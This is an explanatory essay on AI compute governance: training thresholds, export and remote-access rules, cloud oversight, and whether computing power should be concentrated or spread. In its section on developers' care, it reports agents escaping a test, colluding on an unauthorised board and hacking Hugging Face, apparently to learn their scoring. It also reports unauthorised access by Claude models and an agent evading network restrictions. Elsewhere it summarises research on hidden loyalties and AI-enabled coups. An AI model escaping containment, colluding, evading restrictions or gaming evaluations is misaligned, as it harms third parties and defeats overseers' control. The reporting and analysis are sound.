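1. **Protected memory.** The server keeps the program and its data where the operator's staff and other software can't read them. Many systems do this by encrypting the memory, with a key that stays inside the processor. Apple relies more on a stripped-down operating system that gives its engineers no way to log in to a running server, and that deletes the user's data after answering the request.
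2. **Measurement.** When the server starts, its hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing even one character of the software would produce a different fingerprint.
3. **Signed proof.** A security chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. It also vouches for a second, public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to that server.
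4. **The check.** The user's device verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. Only if both are correct does it encrypt the request with the server's public key and send it.

If an Apple engineer secretly installed a version of the software that saved every question, its fingerprint would be different, so iPhones would not send it anything. Apple could add that version to the approved list, but the list is public and nobody can quietly delete entries from it. Apple also publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. iPhones send their requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple and makes it hard to single out one person's requests.

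This is much stronger than a promise in a privacy policy, but users still have to trust the hardware. Apple itself designs the server's chip, the phone and the software that does the checking. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the protected-memory systems of Intel and AMD. Some attacks reveal secret data through indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. Others require physical access to the machine, which is easiest for the data centre's owner to get. Unmitigated Risk argues that none of these systems is yet strong enough for a company to rely on for legal compliance if a determined attacker has physical access to the machine.

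Hiding data from the provider also hides misuse. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It couldn't do this if only the customer could read the conversations. A provider could run an automatic filter inside the protected program, but its staff would have trouble finding out what the filter had missed.

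Confidential computing does not stop a data-centre owner from shutting down a service or making it worse. Apple could close Private Cloud Compute, or replace the model with a worse one and add the new software to the approved list. Every iPhone would then check the new software, find it on the list and accept it. A cloud company can also switch off a customer's server even if it cannot read anything on it.

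A customer who was running an open-weight model can still move it to another provider, but someone using a closed model may have no model to move, even if their privacy is equally good.

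## How do governments use concentrated computing to regulate AI?

The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 was an emergency order about one model. Governments also write standing rules for the chips and data centres that AI needs, an approach called compute governance. In late 2026 these rules mostly apply to companies that train very large models, export advanced chips or rent them out in bulk. They have little effect on home computers, though some people think that will have to change.

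### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that compute is easier to regulate than the other things needed to build AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. AI chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and only a few companies can make them.

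Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a big building with its own cooling, so officials can often find it through permits, power supplies or satellite images. They can't find a model's weights that way, because weights are just a file. A gaming PC running an AI model looks much the same from outside as one running a game.

Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. But once someone publishes software, anyone can copy it and nobody can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A government could seize home computers, but it would have to go to each house.

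Officials can also count chips and look up their speeds. Measuring what software can do is much harder, and a model's size doesn't reliably indicate its abilities, since a small model can beat a much larger one at some tasks. Sales figures for home computers show roughly how much computing power people have bought, but not how much of it they use for AI.

The concentrated supply chain lets a government influence most of the world's AI chips through a few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Few developers can make a frontier model, which also helps regulators until the weights are public. A few large manufacturers make the chips in home computers too, so a government could restrict those chips at the factory, but this would affect hundreds of millions of people who have no interest in training AI.

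Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting consumer hardware from the rules as far as possible. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so rules aimed at data-centre AI chips would affect little other computing.

Supporters of regulating AI through computing power admit that this approach doesn't cover some dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and a similar model could help someone design a pathogen. Researchers with one GPU and $200 removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

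The main reason for regulating training as well as use is that training a frontier model requires a large data centre, which a government can find, while a finished model can run in many places the government can't find.

### How a training threshold works

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

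The usual estimate of a training run's size is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each training token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so only those weights are included in the calculation.

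Covenant-72B, the strongest of the models trained over the internet, had 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion training tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about a twentieth of the EU threshold. A model of the same size would reach 10²⁵ operations if it were trained on about 23 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the threshold, according to the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use.

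An RTX 5090 running at full speed would need about 750 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so nobody will cross it by accident at home. A run of that size would cost about $52 million at the cloud prices and chip efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024.

US state laws use a higher threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

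A threshold is easy to apply only if developers report their figures honestly. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU and US rules both relied on developers' own figures. Neither government had an independent technical way to check them.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence to send them to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

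The US government has changed its rules on which chips can be sold to China. The Trump administration licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case but did not allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s under these licences (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

These controls covered shipping chips but not renting them. A Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre, because the US Commerce Department didn't count the sale of computing capacity as an export. In November 2026 the department issued a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will give a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

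A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits, this is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 1,800 RTX 5090s. This is fairly strict, since 760 H100s running at 30% of their top speed would take about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. They can't avoid the rule by training a model themselves and supplying it to such a company. Data centres that share work count as one, which makes it harder for a customer to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred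 chips at each.

The rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had urged Congress to change the law. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

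The rule's opponents may now benefit from an argument made for a similar Senate bill. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that when bad actors trained AI on chips under US jurisdiction, the department had "no authority to require a license". The government could reply that the new rule regulates what happens to exported chips, which the department already had the power to control.

### Checking where the chips are

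Export controls also fail if a buyer in one country secretly sends the chips to another. The proposed Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to show where they are. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed options including inspections, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

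In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. The check gives only a rough location and doesn't show what the chip is doing.

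Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. Around the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its software, which can report the locations of chips for government audits.

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would pressure allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three have a good chance of becoming law.

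### What cloud companies could do for regulators

A government can't easily watch every AI developer, but most developers rent their chips from a few cloud companies that already know a lot about them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments regulate developers through these companies, much as governments require airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some.

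Suppose a start-up wants to rent 20,000 chips for three months. The cloud company would have four roles:

- As a **securer**, it protects the start-up's model and data from thieves.
- As a **record keeper**, it logs who rented the chips and how much computing they used.
- As a **verifier**, it checks the start-up's identity and whether the work matches what the start-up has reported to the government.
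- As an **enforcer**, it limits or cuts off the start-up's access if the start-up breaks the rules.

Cloud companies can do much of this monitoring without reading customers' files. They already record chip-hours for billing, and can see how the chips are connected and how heavily they are used. From this they can estimate the total number of operations and guess whether the customer is training a model or running one. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

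Heim and colleagues accept that cloud companies can't yet check finer details, such as what data a model was trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

Checking customers' identities is technically the simplest part. Under Executive Order 14110, cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models, but Trump revoked the order. The November rule restores some checks for a narrower purpose. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether their customers belong to companies from restricted countries, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

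A customer can still divide its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they would have to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply there, but a company is less likely to cut off its own AI division than to cut off a customer.

The table shows where each instrument stood in early December 2026.

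| Instrument | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU training threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| California and New York thresholds | More than 10²⁶ operations | California's in force; New York's from 1 January 2027 |
| US chip export controls | Sending advanced chips to listed countries or companies | In force |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP for a company from a restricted country | Took effect on 19 November 2026; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
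| US federal identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Under Executive Order 14110, renting from a US cloud company | Order revoked in January 2025; narrower ownership checks under the remote-access rule |
| US chip location checks | Sending advanced chips abroad | In the planned defence bill; not yet law |

None of these prevents an American or European from buying a gaming PC and running an open-weight model on it, but export controls do affect some buyers elsewhere. The 2023 US limits cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so Nvidia has sold slower versions of its top gaming cards in China.

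### A limit on what one person may own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would go much further. They believe that an AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to build one safely. On the website of their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024". People could presumably own more if they let someone monitor the GPUs.

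Proponents of such a low limit argue that setting it too low would deny a few people the chance to work on interesting projects, while setting it too high would lead to everyone's death. They therefore see no reason to look for the largest data centre that would still be safe. They also note that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the limit.

A limit of eight H100s would affect almost no home computers. An RTX 5090 is equivalent to about 0.42 of an H100, so a person would need about 19 of them to exceed the limit, at a cost of about $125,000 at late-2026 prices. Someone with eight H100s would have 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to run a 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4, which has over a trillion weights. The limit would therefore not stop a wealthy enthusiast from running the largest open-weight models at home.

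The limit on unmonitored computing would affect small companies, university laboratories and groups that train models over the internet. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, so a laboratory could keep one H100 server without monitoring but not two. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s, so all of them would have been over the limit.

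Eight H100s seem far too few to be dangerous today. At 30% of their top speed, they would need about 130 years to do 10²⁵ operations. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people who study existing models will eventually find better algorithms for building powerful AI with much less computing, so they also want to ban AI research. The ban is a much larger restriction than the chip limit, but without it the limit would probably have to keep falling.

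Home computers will also get faster. If the speed of gaming cards doubled every two and a half years, a single card would pass the limit in about 11 years. Governments would then have to either raise the limit, which the argument about algorithms counts against, or monitor ordinary gamers.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten had a similar argument about Plan A, a proposal for international control of AI chips. According to one of them, Plan A suggests that if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might have to cap it, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or do both. A reader who builds home servers from old data-centre parts could accept limits only on machines that need more electricity than an ordinary household socket can supply.

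Others replied that AI chips differ enough from gaming chips for a regulator to restrict only the AI chips. This is reasonable while the performance gap is large. But both kinds mostly multiply and add numbers, and chip makers would have a strong incentive to design products that fall just below any legal limit.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to make such restrictions harder to pass. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It requires any state or local restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

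The law defines computing resources broadly, including software, encryption and machine learning as well as hardware. It also lists interests that can justify a restriction, such as preventing fraud and dealing with nuisance from data centres. Companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure must have a policy for managing the risks.

ALEC, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version for other states to copy. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed their own measures in 2025.

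Montana would have trouble defending an eight-chip limit under its own law. The state would have to show that the danger was real and that a less restrictive rule would not be enough, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. But if Congress passed the limit, it would apply in Montana too, because a state law can't override a valid federal one.

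The law also restrains only governments, so OpenAI can still close a Montanan's account and Nvidia can still charge whatever it likes for a graphics card. The right to compute helps people who own a capable computer much more than people who can only afford to rent one.

### Privacy and the abuse of power

Regulating computing can easily turn into surveillance, because people now do so much of their work and private life on computers. To limit this risk, Sastry and colleagues propose monitoring only the largest customers and collecting only a few facts, such as the number of chip-hours used. A company that spends $50 million on a training run has trade secrets to protect, but records of its chip use reveal very little about any private person.

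This answer works for training but not for everyday use of AI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training does. A regulator looking for someone who is using a chatbot to plan an attack may need to see what people ask it.

Governments could also misuse the controls. Sastry and colleagues discuss a chip that needs a digital licence from a regulator and slows down or stops when the licence expires. A government could use this to stop a dangerous training run, but it could also shut down a critic's servers, as could a hacker who obtained the keys. Sastry and colleagues think such a mechanism could be justified only if the expected harm from AI were extremely high. They recommend legal limits on what regulators can demand, protection for whistleblowers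 and court review.

Those safeguards work only if the government follows them. A country with weak courts could buy the same chips and use the same off switch without any of the protections. The Fable 5 suspension shows that even in a country with strong courts, a government can act before anyone has reviewed its evidence.

### Who bears the cost

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, so new rules often help the companies that already lead. Thresholds reduce this problem because a start-up would have to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run to reach them. Heim and colleagues therefore expect the effect on competition to be limited.

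That is probably right about the direct costs, but the cloud companies' role is more troubling. A start-up might have to show its plans to Google or Microsoft, which sell competing models, and could lose access to its chips if either company decided it had broken a rule. Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulators make these decisions and cloud companies carry them out. They also worry that cloud companies would be too lenient if they made the decisions themselves, since they earn money from every customer they accept.

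Countries with few data centres have less say in how AI is regulated. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can.

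The US government has some reason to worry about smuggling, since buyers have diverted hundreds of thousands of chips to China. But the exemption also pushes these countries towards renting from American companies, which is the dependence that "sovereign AI" programmes are meant to reduce. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme needs many countries to join, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Countries will be reluctant to join if they have no part in writing the rules.

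### When training gets cheaper

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with the same computing. Suppose the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. Developers could then produce a dangerous ability that once required a regulated training run with a run well below the threshold.

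Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing, so regulators will continue to see new abilities first in a few large companies. This gives governments time to prepare before those abilities spread. That is a good reason to monitor the most capable models, but monitoring them doesn't keep an ability out of reach for long. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even after much better models exist.

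Developers can also deliberately get around a threshold by building on an existing model, or by training a smaller one and letting it do more computation for each answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's non-binding code all apply to training and place no obligations on inference. Developers could also spread a training run across many small sites connected over the internet, though such runs are still far smaller than frontier runs.

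A fixed threshold catches more models every year as training runs grow. Some researchers have recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. A higher threshold would spare developers of models that are no longer unusual, but it would also exempt more of the dangerous models that can now be trained with less computing. Sastry and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

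Chips that securely count their own operations could help regulators check large training runs. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If that is right, they would not be widespread before 2031, and regulators would still have no reliable count from the chips already in use.

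## Is AI safer when computing power is concentrated or spread?

Governments can regulate AI through chips only because a few companies own most of them. Some people think this is a good reason to keep computing power concentrated, since officials can watch a few companies and order them to stop. Others think concentration is the larger danger, because whoever controls the machines may one day hardly need anyone else's consent.

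### The case for concentration

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass were enough. In that world, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, no government could have collected all the glass, and a small number of people would have destroyed many cities.

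Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

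Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Some AI systems will be able to help one person or a small group cause mass harm.
2. If millions of people can use such a system freely, a few of them will cause that harm.
3. Governments can oversee a few owners of large data centres and make them stop, but they can't do this with millions of people.
4. Therefore the most dangerous AI capabilities should stay in a few data centres.

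Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt such destruction whatever the punishment. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of doing so, then:

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one attempt is 63% with a million users, and an attempt is almost certain with ten million. With five owners, the chance would be one in 200,000 if each were as safe as an average person.

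Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not own the machines that make it. This would be a cloud service for DNA, with the same rationale as keeping dangerous AI models in data centres.

Restricting access to materials can prevent a danger only when the danger requires something scarce, as Bostrom accepts. Large data centres are scarce, but the weights of a published model are harder to restrict because copies may be anywhere.

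Yudkowsky and Soares also want computing power to be easy to control, but they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone no matter who builds it. They see an advantage in having only a few large data centres because governments could shut them all down. Their proposed limit on unmonitored chips is meant to keep such a shutdown possible.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, develop this position for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor frontier AI and stop it everywhere. Countries could build it before agreeing to use it. Barnett and Scher then want an international halt, which might last decades, until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue safely.

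### The case for spreading

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders and civil servants to run the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power. Their argument, with the conclusion that supporters of spreading draw from it, is roughly:

1. People who want to seize or abuse power need the cooperation of many others, who can refuse.
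2. AI may come to do much of the work for which leaders now need those people.
3. Whoever controls the machines will then need less cooperation.
4. Therefore no small group should control the machines that do most of the work.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could go wrong. A head of state or chief executive could have an AI workforce that obeys no one else. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people later use, perhaps in an army. A few officials could have sole access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as weapons development and persuasion. All three depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in these areas.

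*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control little by little, without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and spending. If competition pushes them to replace people with AI, they will depend on people less and may pay less attention to what people want.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That may be wrong, because a society in serious trouble might become unable to pay for ever larger data centres, which would give people time to respond.

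Kulveit and colleagues' argument also gives only partial support to spreading computing power. Doing so would prevent one company from controlling everything, but people could still lose their influence. A thousand competing companies with equal computing power might feel more pressure to replace their staff with AI than a single company with no rivals.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes a more directly political case in *All Watched Over* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center," and Barak asks who would rule that country. He answers that nobody should: "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He applies this even to a well-meaning AI, because he doesn't think a model's good character can replace democracy.

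Barak accepts that AI is dangerous. But he points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when the US National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, and he thinks the loss of freedom wasn't worth it in either case. The comparison is less persuasive against Bostrom's argument, because a country can recover from being too relaxed about spies but might not recover from a black ball.

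Bostrom concedes that central power carries serious dangers. To show how much policing a severe vulnerability could require, he imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, while AI analyzes the recordings for signs of an attack. He admits that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure because a bad regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

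The formula for the chance of an attempt can support this side too. If each of five owners has a 1% chance of trying to seize power each year, the chance of at least one attempt over 20 years is again about 63%. The 1% is invented, because nobody knows the real figure. But five owners are far safer than a million users only if great power doesn't make people much more likely to abuse it.

The two dangers may also be connected. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out and would have few people to supervise it. This would give an AI with goals of its own a good opportunity to pursue them.

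### Has wider access caused more harm?

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

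This result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Trained biologists might also benefit more from the same advice. No one seems to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults whether they had experienced a cyber incident, first in June 2026, around the launch of Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports no detectable increase in the share who had.

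A large wave of AI-assisted crime against ordinary people would probably have appeared in these polls, but a smaller one might not have. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an October survey of 2,015 people. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 32% of American adults had experienced an online scam or attack in the previous year. If the cyber polls were about as large as the October survey, and about a third of people reported an incident, as Pew's figure suggests, a rise of less than three percentage points could be due to chance. A rise that small could still mean several million more people.

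The polls also missed attacks on hospitals and companies unless the respondents were affected and knew it. They covered only three months, when the strongest models were still closed and had safeguards against misuse. They are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if everyone had the weights of the strongest models.

Longer trends are less reassuring but harder to attribute to AI. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime victimization climbs to record high* reports that the share of people who said they had been victims of cybercrime rose to 44% over five years. Most of that rise came before the AI models of 2026 existed.

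### How careful are the few owners?

If a few companies are to keep the most dangerous AI, they must at least be able to control it. OpenAI failed to do so in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first what had happened.

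METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

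OpenAI wasn't alone. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

These incidents are evidence against trusting large, well-funded developers to contain their own systems. They are weaker evidence for spreading computing power, because if two of the best-funded developers can't contain their agents, thousands of smaller groups running equally capable ones would probably have more accidents. A single accident at a large company could be much bigger, though, because few other organisations can run 1,200 frontier agents at once.

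Later events are better evidence for concentration. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until the 28th. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped more of its work in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

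The pauses were possible because a few executives could stop most of the relevant work. Nobody could have arranged a pause among thousands of independent developers, or paused copies of an open-weight model already on people's computers. The US government also benefits from the small number of developers. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026).

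But the companies chose when to pause and could choose when to resume. They also acted after their systems had broken into other people's computers. It would be more impressive if a company paused for months because of a risk that had not yet caused any harm, while a competitor carried on.

In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55%, and a bad thing according to 13%. Public worry doesn't prove that a company is careless, but it matters for accountability because people who disagree with a company's decisions can't vote its directors out. They must rely on governments, which have so far left most of these decisions to the companies.

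Employees are another check. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people at AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help slow the pace of progress. An AI company still needs its researchers, so it has to take them seriously. Davidson and colleagues fear that this kind of dependence will disappear. AI seems to be taking on more of the work at these companies. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

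### Attackers and defenders

Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Defenders can run such a model on their own machines without waiting for a company to approve them, and they avoid the filters on closed models.

Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, believes that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks this is exaggerated. A ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can replace its computer systems.

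The spread of capabilities helps defenders most when they can fix a problem once for everybody. For example, a software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to all its customers. But if 10,000 hospitals use the program and 95% install the repair within a month, 500 are still vulnerable.

Protecting people from biological attacks is harder. A laboratory might design a vaccine quickly, but manufacturers then have to produce it and doctors have to give it to billions of people. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

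In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people, so that the spread of powerful tools becomes less dangerous. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this approach because they say an openly released model could greatly increase the risk from biological weapons.

People who favour concentration are right that defensive technology can't be relied on to stop every attack. Buterin's proposal to develop it is still useful to them, because model weights can leak and other countries will eventually develop similar models. Secure software and better protection against disease are worth having whether computing power is concentrated or spread, but they are a less convincing reason to publish dangerous weights now, before the defences exist.

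### Using the time before capabilities spread

The strongest open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, so society has a little time to prepare for each new capability. A company can first give its model to defenders, who fix what they can before others get a similar one.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws by itself. It gave the model to a group of partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and AWS, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the project claims to have found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

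In June, notable organisations disclosed about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities, more than three times the highest monthly number before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). Some of these flaws will remain open for months on the computers of customers who don't update their software, and attackers can use the public reports to find them.

Defenders have little time to prepare before open-weight models match the cyber abilities of frontier models, and they may soon have less. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI has warned that a smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. As of October, Epoch AI put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, and Mythos Preview had appeared about that long before. AISI considers Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps it has observed, so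 open-weight developers may need longer than usual to match it. Even so, defenders should probably plan on having months rather than years.

A few months can be enough to repair widely used software. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* similarly argues that an American lead of about seven months over China gives companies and the government time to strengthen their defences. But that is not enough time to build vaccine factories or replace the old computers in every hospital.

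When the company gives defenders early access, it also partly decides who counts as a defender. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world. A small hospital or a company in a poorer country may depend on them to pass on the benefits, and may be less protected when similar capabilities reach attackers.

### Would a home computer balance a data centre?

One gaming card can't match OpenAI's fleet of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Even millions of gaming cards wouldn't restore the check on power that Davidson and colleagues worry about losing, because a ruler who had replaced soldiers and clerks with AI would need nothing from the cards' owners.

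The graphics card gives its owner independence on a smaller scale. A journalist can use a local model to search leaked documents without showing them to an AI company. An opposition party can keep translating and drafting even if the government tells AI providers to cut the party off. This independence is valuable, especially in a country with weak courts, but it helps only while people can still publish what they find and vote based on it.

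Checking the work of a large fleet takes much more computing power. Suppose an independent body wanted to repeat 1% of what OpenAI's machines do and look for signs of abuse. If repeating a task took as much computing power as doing it the first time, the body would need about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or about 41,000 gaming cards. A government laboratory or a large university consortium could conceivably run that many chips, but a household could not. The body would also need a legal right to see the work.

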